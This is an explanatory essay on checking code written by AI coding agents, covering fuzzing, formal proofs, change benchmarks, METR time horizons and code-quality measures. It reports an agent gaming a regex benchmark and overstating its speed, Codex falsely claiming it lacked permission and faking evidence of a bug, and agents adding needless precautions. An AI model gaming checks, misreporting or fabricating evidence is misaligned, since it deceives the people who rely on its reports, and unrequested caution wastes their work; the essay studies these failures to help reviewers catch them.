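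Fuzzing can also replace hand-written tests as the routine way of checking code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes Centaur, a hardware company where he worked, which had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were constantly generating and running tests. The company had virtually no hand-written tests and did not review code by default. Luu argues that this approach suits coding agents because it now takes little effort to set up. Several programmers who tried something similar told him that it immediately found bugs, including some that agents had missed when asked to audit the code or "test more". These are anecdotes from people who chose to contact him, but trying the method on one's own program takes little effort.

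A fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss a program that runs normally but returns the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work and which automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A rebuild or port is easier to check, because testers can run the new program and the original on the same generated inputs and look for differences.

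### Right answers, far too slowly

In 2026, a programmer benchmarked a Rust rewrite of SQLite that language models had written. The rewrite passed its tests, but a simple look-up took 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times longer than the 0.09 milliseconds SQLite took.

SQLite stores each table in order of an internal row number. If a programmer declares a column as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, SQLite treats `id` as another name for the row number and can go almost straight to the right row. The rewrite recognised only the built-in names, such as `rowid`, so it read the whole table when a query asked for a particular `id`. A test that compared answers could not reveal the problem because the rewrite still found the right row every time.

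The benchmark's table had only 100 rows, so the scan accounts for only part of the delay. The rewrite also repeated a lot of work for each statement, such as reloading the table definitions. On a large table, the scan would cause most of the delay. A search through a million sorted rows takes about 20 comparisons, while a scan can take a million.

This was one developer's project, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. But the mistake is easy to make in any rebuild, because SQLite's speed here depends on one small rule connecting two parts of the program, and leaving the rule out doesn't change the query results.

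An agent that is also given a speed test can overfit to that too. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu left GPT-5.6 Sol to work for a month on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. It had almost no supervision but was told not to overfit to the benchmark. The aim was to beat Rust's regex library, which is among the fastest available, on a broad set of benchmarks called rebar.

| Measurement | Speed compared with Rust's regex library |
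|---|---|
| Agent's reported result on rebar | 1.4 times faster |
| Held-out searches from another project | 10 times slower, and some never finished |
| The same searches, after more work by an agent that knew a held-out set existed | 2.4 times slower |
| rebar, run according to its own rules | 1.5 times slower |

The agent had changed how rebar called its engine, which allowed shortcuts that the benchmark doesn't permit. After further work, the agent reported that the engine was 1.28 times faster than Rust's library. Luu looked for another minute and found that, for one pattern, the engine returned the number of matches without reading the text. After another batch of such problems was fixed, the engine was 1.4 times slower.

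Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that its numbers are less reliable than usual. He deliberately left out safeguards to see what would happen. Two of his observations are still useful to anyone who commissions this kind of work. Large benchmark suites used to be hard to game, but an agent can now game one without being asked. Telling the agent that a held-out set existed also improved its general performance more than telling it not to cheat did, though Luu hasn't tried this often enough to know whether it works elsewhere.

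### What a machine-checked proof adds

Tests try only some inputs, but a proof can cover every input of a stated kind. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, in the language of a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq. An agent then writes the proof. A small part of the checker, called the kernel, verifies each step by fixed rules, however convincing the agent's explanation is, so nobody has to read the proof.

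Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a firm that specialises in verification, and they started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test already specifies that the program should not crash on any input. A fuzzer normally tries as many inputs as time allows, but Claude proved that the specification holds for every input.

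According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test entry points cannot crash on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in the widely used library libexpat. A proof can't be completed while such errors remain, so attempting one exposes them. Where Claude changed a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove correct,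 so the count of 123 libraries is not a success rate.

Claude worked on the compiled programs instead of their source code. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this removes the need to trust the compiler. That is an advantage because the compiler Regehr tested could have turned correct C code into a faulty program.

### Where the guarantee ends

Each of the 123 libraries has a proof that it doesn't crash, make a memory error or fail one of its own internal checks under the stated conditions. A library with such a proof could still return wrong answers. Each proof also applies only to a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and faulty hardware among the risks left out. Most laptops and phones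 don't have RISC-V processors, so their copies of the libraries contain different machine code.

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program they have proved. That seems right, particularly now that agents can produce proofs so easily. A reader who hears that a library is "verified" will probably assume that the proof covers much more than the absence of crashes.

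A test of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, shows where bugs can remain. Ten agents had built lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One main theorem states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needs its other proofs, which cover the compression format itself.

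*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the programmer kirancodes used a Claude agent to look for bugs in a program verified in Lean. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that they would not discourage the agent from searching. Sixteen fuzzers then ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two bugs outside it.

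- lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs, believed whatever size a ZIP file gave for its contents. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the claim first.
- Lean's own runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on, added 24 bytes to the amount of memory requested. If the request was close to the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum wrapped around to about 23 bytes, and the program then wrote far more than that into the space.

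The second bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the bug.

A specification can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. A model received a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). Its Lean statement required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false claim.

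Tolmach and Klaus argue that specifications need expert attention. This suits their employer, which sells formal verification, but the figures they cite support the argument. When models wrote formal specifications of existing systems, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the actual code. In one case, Claude was asked to describe how a particular program keeps its servers in agreement, and it essentially returned the textbook method from the original research paper.

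Google DeepMind addresses this problem by having people approve the specification before agents start on the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties to be proved. Anyone relying on the result has to trust those 26,000 lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proof but still a long and difficult document.

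Fuzzing can help check the specification too. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that testers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on it and on the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that behaved differently turned out to be known edge cases. Testers could not have found these differences from the proof alone, because it showed only that the interpreter followed the description, not that it behaved like Python itself.

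### Evidence the agent makes itself

Unlike a proof checker's verdict, most of the evidence that agents offer depends on their honesty, including their reports of tests they have run. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find which commit in a given range of dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a commit outside that range. After Luu rejected it and one or two others that were obviously wrong, Codex named a plausible one. Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, and Codex replied that it had written a test that confirmed the theory.

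Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a separate automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing afterwards. It still seemed wrong to Luu, who tried both versions by hand and could not reproduce the difference. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that made the bug appear to exist.

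The next commit Codex named was the right one, and Luu says the exercise saved him a lot of time overall. This is a single case with a model that is now old, though a much newer model also produced misleading results in the regex engine case. It is worrying that each request for stronger evidence produced something more convincing but no more accurate. A reviewer who accepted the test, or even the video, would have changed code that had nothing to do with the bug.

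Running the check somewhere the agent could not alter would have helped. An agent can still write the test, but a person or an independent script should run it on the real program, both with the bug and without it. A test that passes in both cases isn't testing the bug. A whole suite can be checked the same way, by putting a known fault back into the program and seeing whether any test fails.

### An order for the checks

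The cheap checks come first here, since a failure in one of them may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Run the original test suite again, from a clean copy and with its normal settings.** This can reveal skipped tests, altered tests and results that depend on the agent's own environment.
2. **Put a few known bugs back in.** If the suite still passes, it isn't checking the behaviour that those bugs affect.
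3. **Run tests the agent has never seen.** A much lower pass rate suggests that the agent fitted the visible tests.
4. **Time ordinary operations at several sizes.** Comparing the new program with the old one on 100, 10,000 and a million records can expose a missing shortcut like the one in the SQLite rewrite. The agent shouldn't have tuned the program on these timings.
5. **Fuzz the new program against the original.** This finds wrong answers on inputs that nobody thought of. If the inputs are independent and none of them fails, three divided by the number of runs limits the failure rate for inputs of that kind.
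6. **Feed it damaged and hostile files, with memory checking switched on.** This looks for crashes and security holes, and needs no right answers to compare against.
7. **Interrupt it.** Cutting the power during a write, filling the disk or having many users change the same record can reveal lost data that an ordinary test run would never show.
8. **Prove the most important properties, if a failure would be costly enough.** A proof can rule out a whole class of faults. Someone other than the agent needs to read the specification and list what it assumes, and the parts outside the proof still need fuzzing.

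## Testing agents on changes to large existing systems

A program that passes every check in the previous section will still need changes once people use it. To change a large system, an agent has to find the right places in code it did not write and leave everything else working. Benchmarks for this job therefore check both that the agent added the new behaviour and that it did not break existing behaviour.

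### How a past change becomes a test

Researchers usually build these tasks from a project's own history.

1. They pick a change that the project's programmers made and accepted, together with the text that asked for it.
2. They restore the code to its state just before the change.
3. They run the project's tests on the old code, then again with the human change added. A test that fails on the old code and passes with the change is called fail-to-pass, and it checks the new behaviour. A test that passes both times is called pass-to-pass, and it catches regressions.
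4. They give the agent the old code and the request, but hide the human change and the fail-to-pass tests.
5. They run both sets of tests on the agent's version. The agent resolves the task only if every test passes.

If the clinic from the first section asked for reminders by text message, the fail-to-pass tests would check that a patient receives a message. The pass-to-pass tests would check that the letters, the appointment list and the billing export still work.

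The project's Git history also contains the human fix, because it keeps every later version of the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its testers delete all history after the request and cut off network access so that models cannot look up the fix. A model may still remember the fix from its training. Remembering it can help an agent pass but is unlikely to make it fail, so this is more of a reason to doubt high scores than low ones.

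### Small changes are nearly solved

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the median human fix changes 25 lines in two files. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. The best models now fail so few tasks that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them.

These scores also look slightly too high. The OpenAI audit mentioned earlier found material faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. Some of the faults may not block a correct solution, and a good guess may be enough to pass other faulty tasks. But the model may well have remembered some of the published fixes.

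SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks, with a median fix of 173 lines in five files. When Scale AI launched the benchmark, which it created, in 2025, it reported that GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.0%, according to Anthropic's own report, as cited by the tracking site LLM Reference.

Scale AI also tested the 2025 models on private commercial code, which was unlikely to be in their training data. GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on public code to 14.9% on private code, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The gap may be different for today's models, but public scores may not apply to a company's private code.

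Scores also depend on the setup. Scale AI runs every model in the same scaffold, and the best score on its list in September was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Morph, a software vendor, compares this with the 89.9% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored on a list of results reported by the companies themselves. Different models lead the two lists, so the scaffold can't account for the whole difference, but scores from the two lists still aren't directly comparable.

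### Scores fall as the change grows

Two benchmarks test agents on much larger changes. In *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must turn one release of a program into the next. In *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent works from a written proposal for a change to a very large system, such as Python, Java or Kubernetes.

| Benchmark | Median lines changed | Median files changed | Best share of tasks resolved |
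|---|---:|---:|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 2 | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 173 | 5 | 93.0% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| RoadmapBench | 3,714 | 51 | 39.1% (Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| LoLBench | 2,774 | 39 | 14% (Opus 5, September 2026) |

The table exaggerates the drop, because the models in the lower rows are weaker than Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.8, the version after Opus 4.7, gives a fairer comparison. It scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The scores still fall steeply. But current models could probably score far higher than 39.1% on RoadmapBench, given how much Claude improved on ProgramBench between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5.

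RoadmapBench has 115 tasks from 17 open-source projects. Each task lists several pieces of new functionality, called targets, and the median task has five. One task is based on a new version of Optuna, a library that searches for good settings for machine-learning models. Among other things, the agent must make Optuna ignore results that break the user's constraints when it reports the best one. The instructions give the names, parameters, default values and error types that the new code must have, but not how to write it.

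Opus 4.7 passed 69% of the targets on average, after weighting for difficulty. On the upgrades it failed to complete, the average was about half. Larger upgrades were harder for every model Xu and colleagues compared. Claude's success rate fell from 48% on the upgrades touching the fewest files to 19% on those touching the most, and it was 15% on upgrades with seven or more targets. Across the models, the average pass rate was 64% for targets that fixed a bug and 36% for those that required a new component.

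The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus 5 resolved far fewer tasks on LoLBench than the older Opus 4.7 did on RoadmapBench, even though the typical LoLBench change is smaller. LoLBench's systems average 2.4 million lines of code, and its proposals leave many more decisions to the agent.

### How one reference broke a whole library

In one RoadmapBench task, an agent must upgrade Falcon, a Python library for building web services. The first of the task's five targets is a system that lets a program check whether the data in an incoming request is in JSON or another format and pass it to the right decoder.

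GPT-5.4 attempted the task. In a file called compiled.py, it referred to another part of the library by its full name, `falcon.routing.converters`. That is normally a reasonable thing to write, but here it failed because of the order in which Falcon loads its own files:

- A program asks Python to load `falcon`.
- Falcon's first file loads `falcon.api`, which needs `falcon.routing`.
- `falcon.routing` loads compiled.py.
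- compiled.py asks for the `routing` part of `falcon`. Python is still loading that part and has not attached it to `falcon` yet, so it stops with an error.

No program could load the library any more, so all five targets failed before any tests ran. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agent's other code was right. Replacing the full name with a relative one, which tells Python to look in the current folder, would fix this.

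Any attempt to use the finished library would have produced this error, so the agent presumably did not try using it after its last edit. The mistake also shows why changing existing code is harder than writing new code from scratch. The line itself was fine, and the agent could only have predicted the problem by knowing how three other files depend on each other.

Stronger models seldom fail because their code won't build or load. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify 3,603 failed targets, and this problem caused only 4% of Opus 4.7's failures. In 55%, the code ran but did the wrong thing. In a typical example of this, a weaker model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote a function to measure inequality that divided by a number where it should have multiplied. The function still passed six of its seven tests.

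### How half the tests can pass while most tasks fail

LoLBench has 100 tasks from 29 systems. In one, the agent must replace Python's parser, the part that works out the grammatical structure of a program. The task is based on a 2020 proposal in which Python's developers explain what is wrong with the old parser and how the new one should work. The agent has to build the new parser inside a codebase of about 1.3 million lines and keep the old one available through a command-line switch.

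The average proposal runs to about 5,000 words but names only 7.3% of the classes (units of code that group data with functions) that the human programmers changed or added. Peng and colleagues tested 28 combinations of six models and five scaffolds on 100 tasks, with one attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, resolving 14 tasks in Claude Code and 14 in mini-SWE-agent. The 95% confidence interval for that 14% is wide, from about 9% to 22%.

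In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests. An agent can pass about half the tests but resolve few tasks. If ten tasks have 20 such tests each, and an agent passes all 20 in one task and 10 in each of the others, it passes 55% of the tests but resolves only one task. Peng and colleagues also report a measure between tests passed and tasks resolved. They matched each test to a section of the proposal and counted a section as complete only if all its tests passed. Opus 5 completed 26.3% of the sections, so many of its passing tests belonged to features that only partly worked.

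Regressions were also a problem. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 73% of the pass-to-pass tests, all of which passed before it made any changes. The other 27% can't be read as the share of features it broke in each system, because a change that stops a program from compiling makes all of its tests fail, and tasks where the agent submitted nothing usable also seem to count as failures. Still, a programmer who took over one of these half-finished changes might have to repair old features before completing the new one.

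### Finding the right code and writing it correctly

Peng and colleagues distinguish perception, which is working out what a proposal requires in a particular codebase, from implementation, which is writing correct code once that is clear. To separate the two, they compared the existing files that each agent edited with those that the human programmers had changed. The agents edited between 37% and 65% of the files the programmers had changed, depending on the agent. They had opened between 46% and 86% of those files, so they sometimes read a file that needed a change but did not edit it.

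The researchers also divided the blame for each failed task among the stages of the work. They could analyse 80 failures by Opus 5 in Claude Code.

| Where the work went wrong | Share of the 80 failures |
|---|---:|
| Understanding the request | 6.9 |
| Planning | 6.2 |
| Finding all the code to change | 25.1 |
| Writing the change | 18.1 |
| Testing it | 13.8 |
| Repairing it after a failed check | 9.9 |

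These numbers are rough. The figure of 25.1 is probably too high, because a fixed rule attributes a failure partly to trouble finding the code whenever the agent edited only some of the files that the human programmers had changed. The rule would also apply to an agent that had a sound design involving fewer files but failed because of an ordinary bug. The figures in the top two rows may be too low, because the language model that judged them was told to report a problem only on clear evidence.

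In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Peng and colleagues gave three agents the same proposals plus a list of files and a description of the interfaces (the functions and classes that other code would use), both taken from the human solution.

| Agent | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14%, $15.30 per task | 34%, $15.20 per task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3%, $11.70 per task | 25%, $10.80 per task |
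| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1%, $0.50 per task | 17%, $0.90 per task |

The additions more than doubled Opus 5's score at no extra cost, so working out what to change was a large part of the difficulty. But the agent still failed 66% of the tasks when it knew which files and interfaces the solution needed, so that knowledge alone was not enough for most tasks.

With the additions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 17%, compared with 14% for Opus 5 without them, at about a seventeenth of the cost. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. The list was taken from the finished solution, which nobody has before starting work, but an engineer who knows the system could write an approximate one. That may be a better use of money than a stronger model.

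### Are the tasks fair?

Low scores would mean little if the instructions were vague, the tests accepted only one particular solution, or the budgets were too small for the work.

Xu and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by having agents of three strengths attempt each one. Expert reviewers then read the records and decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. They repaired 45 of the 115 tasks, in about three rounds each. The repairs raised Opus 4.6's score from 19.1% to 30.4%, GLM-5.1's from 17.4% to 20.4% and Kimi-K2.5's from 6.1% to 7.1%.

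Critics would therefore have been right about the first draft of RoadmapBench. The repairs helped the strongest of these models most, presumably because the weaker ones would have failed those tasks anyway. Any remaining faults will also matter more as models improve.

LoLBench deliberately leaves decisions to the agent, so some vagueness is part of what it measures. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal may depend on discussions elsewhere that the agent never sees. They don't report a round of repairs like the one for RoadmapBench, and some of the 86 failures are probably unfair. The experiment with added interfaces suggests that vagueness doesn't explain most of the failures.

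LoLBench's fail-to-pass tests use only a system's public commands and functions, to avoid requiring a particular solution. The researchers rejected any generated test that used a new name not given in the proposal. They also checked whether the tests were too easy to pass by making 1,688 versions of the human solutions that each violated a requirement. The projects' original tests missed 39% of these versions. After the researchers added 754 tests, the share missed fell to 4%.

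The added tests must have lowered LoLBench's scores somewhat. But the same result also means that benchmarks that rely on a project's original tests may count many wrong solutions as correct, so SWE-bench's high scores deserve at least as much suspicion as LoLBench's low ones.

The complaint about budgets is weaker. RoadmapBench allowed two hours per task, and most models gained little after 200 steps, although Opus 4.7 continued to improve. Only 0.5% of the failed targets failed because an agent ran out of time, steps or memory. One of those agents, running Opus 4.6, spent 249 steps on a single upgrade without writing any of the required functions. It moved folders around and then ran the same file-counting command repeatedly, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

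LoLBench allowed agents six hours per task. Opus 5 used about one hour per task in Claude Code and three in mini-SWE-agent, where it also generated five times as many tokens, but it resolved 14 tasks in both. By contrast, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's 49 failures in OpenCode were timeouts.

Neither benchmark shows the agent any of the fail-to-pass tests. Comparing ProgramBench with MirrorCode suggests that visible tests would help more than extra hours. Hiding the tests seems fair, because programmers on real projects often have to write such tests themselves.

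### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Benchmarks leave out much of the surrounding work, so it helps to look at what happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents handle the tasks of the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

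| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This may be because monitoring mostly requires reading and reporting, while serving code has to be fast and fit into a large system that is already in use.

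These figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and the task lengths are also estimates. Researchers also choose what to give an agent, and they may keep for themselves the jobs they expect it to fail. Small budgets probably don't explain the failures, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. An attempt at a LoLBench task with Opus 5 in Claude Code cost about $15.

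### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

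chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model itself works.

The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. That figure is now very old, and METR's tasks have become too easy to set an upper limit on the newest models' abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

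A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. To apply METR's formula to OpenAI's October figures, we can treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. Fitting the curve to the success rates of 46% and 35% at those points gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March. These are rough estimates from two points each, but they suggest rapid progress. The October 2026 agents are far more capable than o3, yet their estimated horizon is barely longer than o3's on METR's tasks, so messier work apparently gives a much shorter horizon.

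In a large codebase, the human time for a task also depends on who does it. Changing the clinic's date format safely might take the program's original author ten minutes, since the author would remember the billing export and the clean-up script. A newcomer might need two days to find them. An agent starts each session more like the newcomer, so a time horizon based on the author's ten minutes would make the job look much easier than it is for the agent.

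A 50% success rate is also too low for long projects. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each piece of work would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance of completing all ten, it would need a 93% success rate on each. Checking and repairing the work after each piece improves the odds considerably, but only if the checks detect the mistakes.

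## Reviewing code that passes its tests but is badly built

A change can pass every test and still cause trouble later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives a small example from a C++ program. The task was to write a function called LOG_WARNING and send every warning in the program through it. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output.

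The user sees the same text either way, because LOG_WARNING also writes to the error output. But if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. A test of the program's current output can't detect this, so somebody has to read the code.

### What "over-complicated" can mean

Reviewers often call agents' code over-complicated or bloated. Those words cover several different faults, and no single number measures all of them.

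| Fault | Common measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Too much branching | Cyclomatic complexity | Whether the branches are necessary |
| Duplicated code | Share of the code that repeats other code | Copies that work the same way but look different |
| Needless layers | Number of other classes that each class depends on, or a reviewer's opinion | Whether a layer has a good purpose |
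| Oversized functions | Lines per function | Whether a long function is easy to follow |
| Special cases for particular tests | Pass rate on held-out tests compared with visible ones | Cases that neither set of tests includes |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a flow chart with *N* boxes and *E* arrows. For one function,

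complexity = *E* − *N* + 2

In most code, cyclomatic complexity equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A related measure, cognitive complexity, adds a penalty for nesting, so three "if" statements in a row score 3 and three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

### Two functions that pass the same four tests

Suppose the clinic books visits in 15-minute slots and needs a function that works out how many slots a visit takes. There are four tests: 10 minutes should take one slot, 15 minutes one, 20 minutes two, and 45 minutes three. One agent writes this:

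```
def slots(minutes):
    return (minutes + 14) // 15
```

The `//` sign divides and rounds down, so adding 14 first makes the answer round up. Another agent writes this:

```
def slots(minutes):
    if minutes == 20:
        return 2
    elif minutes == 45:
        return 3
    else:
        return 1
```

Both functions pass all four tests. The short function's flow chart has two boxes (the calculation and the exit) and one arrow, so its complexity is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The long function's flow chart has six boxes (two decisions, three results and an exit) and seven arrows, so its complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. The long function also books one slot for a 60-minute visit, which needs four.

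Here the lower number belongs to the better function, but that is partly luck. An agent could also have stored the four answers in a table and looked them up:

```
def slots(minutes):
    return {10: 1, 15: 1, 20: 2, 45: 3}[minutes]
```

This has no branches, so its complexity is 1, but it crashes on any visit length that isn't in the tests. If the clinic decided that new patients need an extra slot, the correct function would need a branch and score worse than the table. Testing a single new input, such as a 60-minute visit, exposes both bad versions, whatever their complexity.

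### Less code, in bigger pieces

Agents do not always write too much code. Yang and colleagues looked at the 207 ProgramBench runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, and in 85% of them the agent's program was shorter than the original. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and a median of 3 files, compared with 15. They also had far fewer functions.

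| Model | Median number of functions (agent / original) | Average lines per function (agent / original) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 / 133 | 29 / 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 / 182 | 35 / 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 / 63 | 42 / 26 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9 / 88 | 26 / 24 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general claim that agents write bloated code, and they only modestly support the complaint about oversized functions. Hardly any reviewer would notice the difference between 25 and 29 lines, though Gemini's functions were considerably longer than the originals. An average can also hide one enormous function among many small ones.

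The comparison favours the agents in some ways. None of their programs passed every test, so their code is shorter partly because it lacks features. The originals may also have code for situations the tests don't cover. Across the whole experiment, agents chose Python for 36% of their runs, while the originals are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++, which often need more lines for the same job. The programs in the comparison were also small by the benchmark's standards.

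Being short doesn't make the code easy to change, either. A programmer can probably cope with 1,200 lines in three files, but putting so much code in so few files would be a serious nuisance in a program fifty times as large. The agents had no reason to plan for later work on the code, because their job ended when they submitted the program.

The evidence of bloat comes mainly from edits to existing code. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, cite earlier studies in which agents' patches (sets of edits) were much longer than reference solutions that reused existing functions. So agents may write too much code when they edit an existing program, even if they tend to give new programs too little structure.

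### Why agents write code like this

One proposed cause is that agents don't find the functions they should reuse. Ma and colleagues tested this with 75 tasks of five steps each. Every step after the first required functions from the original project and functions the agent had written in earlier steps.

Agents read 83.6% of the project's relevant code in the first step but only 35.4% in the fifth. They read nearly all of the functions they had written earlier, but often didn't reuse them. Every combination of model and scaffold read at least 98.9% of these functions but failed to call between 14% and 33% of them, even though the instructions listed them and encouraged reuse. Showing agents the full source of their earlier work barely helped. Failure to find existing code therefore explains only part of why agents don't reuse it.

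Ma and colleagues count a function as duplicated if the agent's code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions called by the original. The share of tasks with such a duplicate rose from 13.8% after one step to 50.8% after five. This count is cumulative, so the agents may have duplicated code at a steady rate. If each step had a constant 13.8% chance of adding a task's first duplicate, 52% of tasks would contain one after five steps (1 − 0.862⁵). The drop in agents' reuse of their own functions, from 83.9% to 69.1%, is better evidence that they got worse.

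Another proposed cause is excessive caution, such as checks for errors that can't occur. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact. In one version, that fact makes some precaution unnecessary, for example because the programming language already rules out the invalid input. Agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2–58.7% of runs, depending on the model and setup. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding them.

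That is good evidence of over-caution, but not all of it ends up in the code. Luo and colleagues also count needless backups and repeated tests, which take time but don't complicate the program. The rate of over-caution rose by up to 68.7 percentage points when the instructions didn't specify how much checking was enough, so users can probably reduce it by setting a limit.

Reviewers can also easily mistake useful checks for bloat. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used a language model to explain why some correct agent patches were longer than the human versions, with "overly defensive" as one of five possible reasons. The model was instructed to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, so if the human had forgotten a necessary check, the model would have counted the agent's check as padding.

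The most popular explanation, that training rewards models only for passing tests, has the least direct evidence. It is plausible, since a tidy solution and a messy one would earn the same reward. But comparing finished models can't confirm it, because their training differs in many other ways. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, reward only one for good structure, and compare their code.

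Feedback during a job is easier to observe. Luu's regex engine, built to beat a visible benchmark, returned a match count without reading the text, which is the same trick as the clinic's lookup table. That was one run with no comparison group, so it shows that a visible target can lead to such code but not how often it does.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

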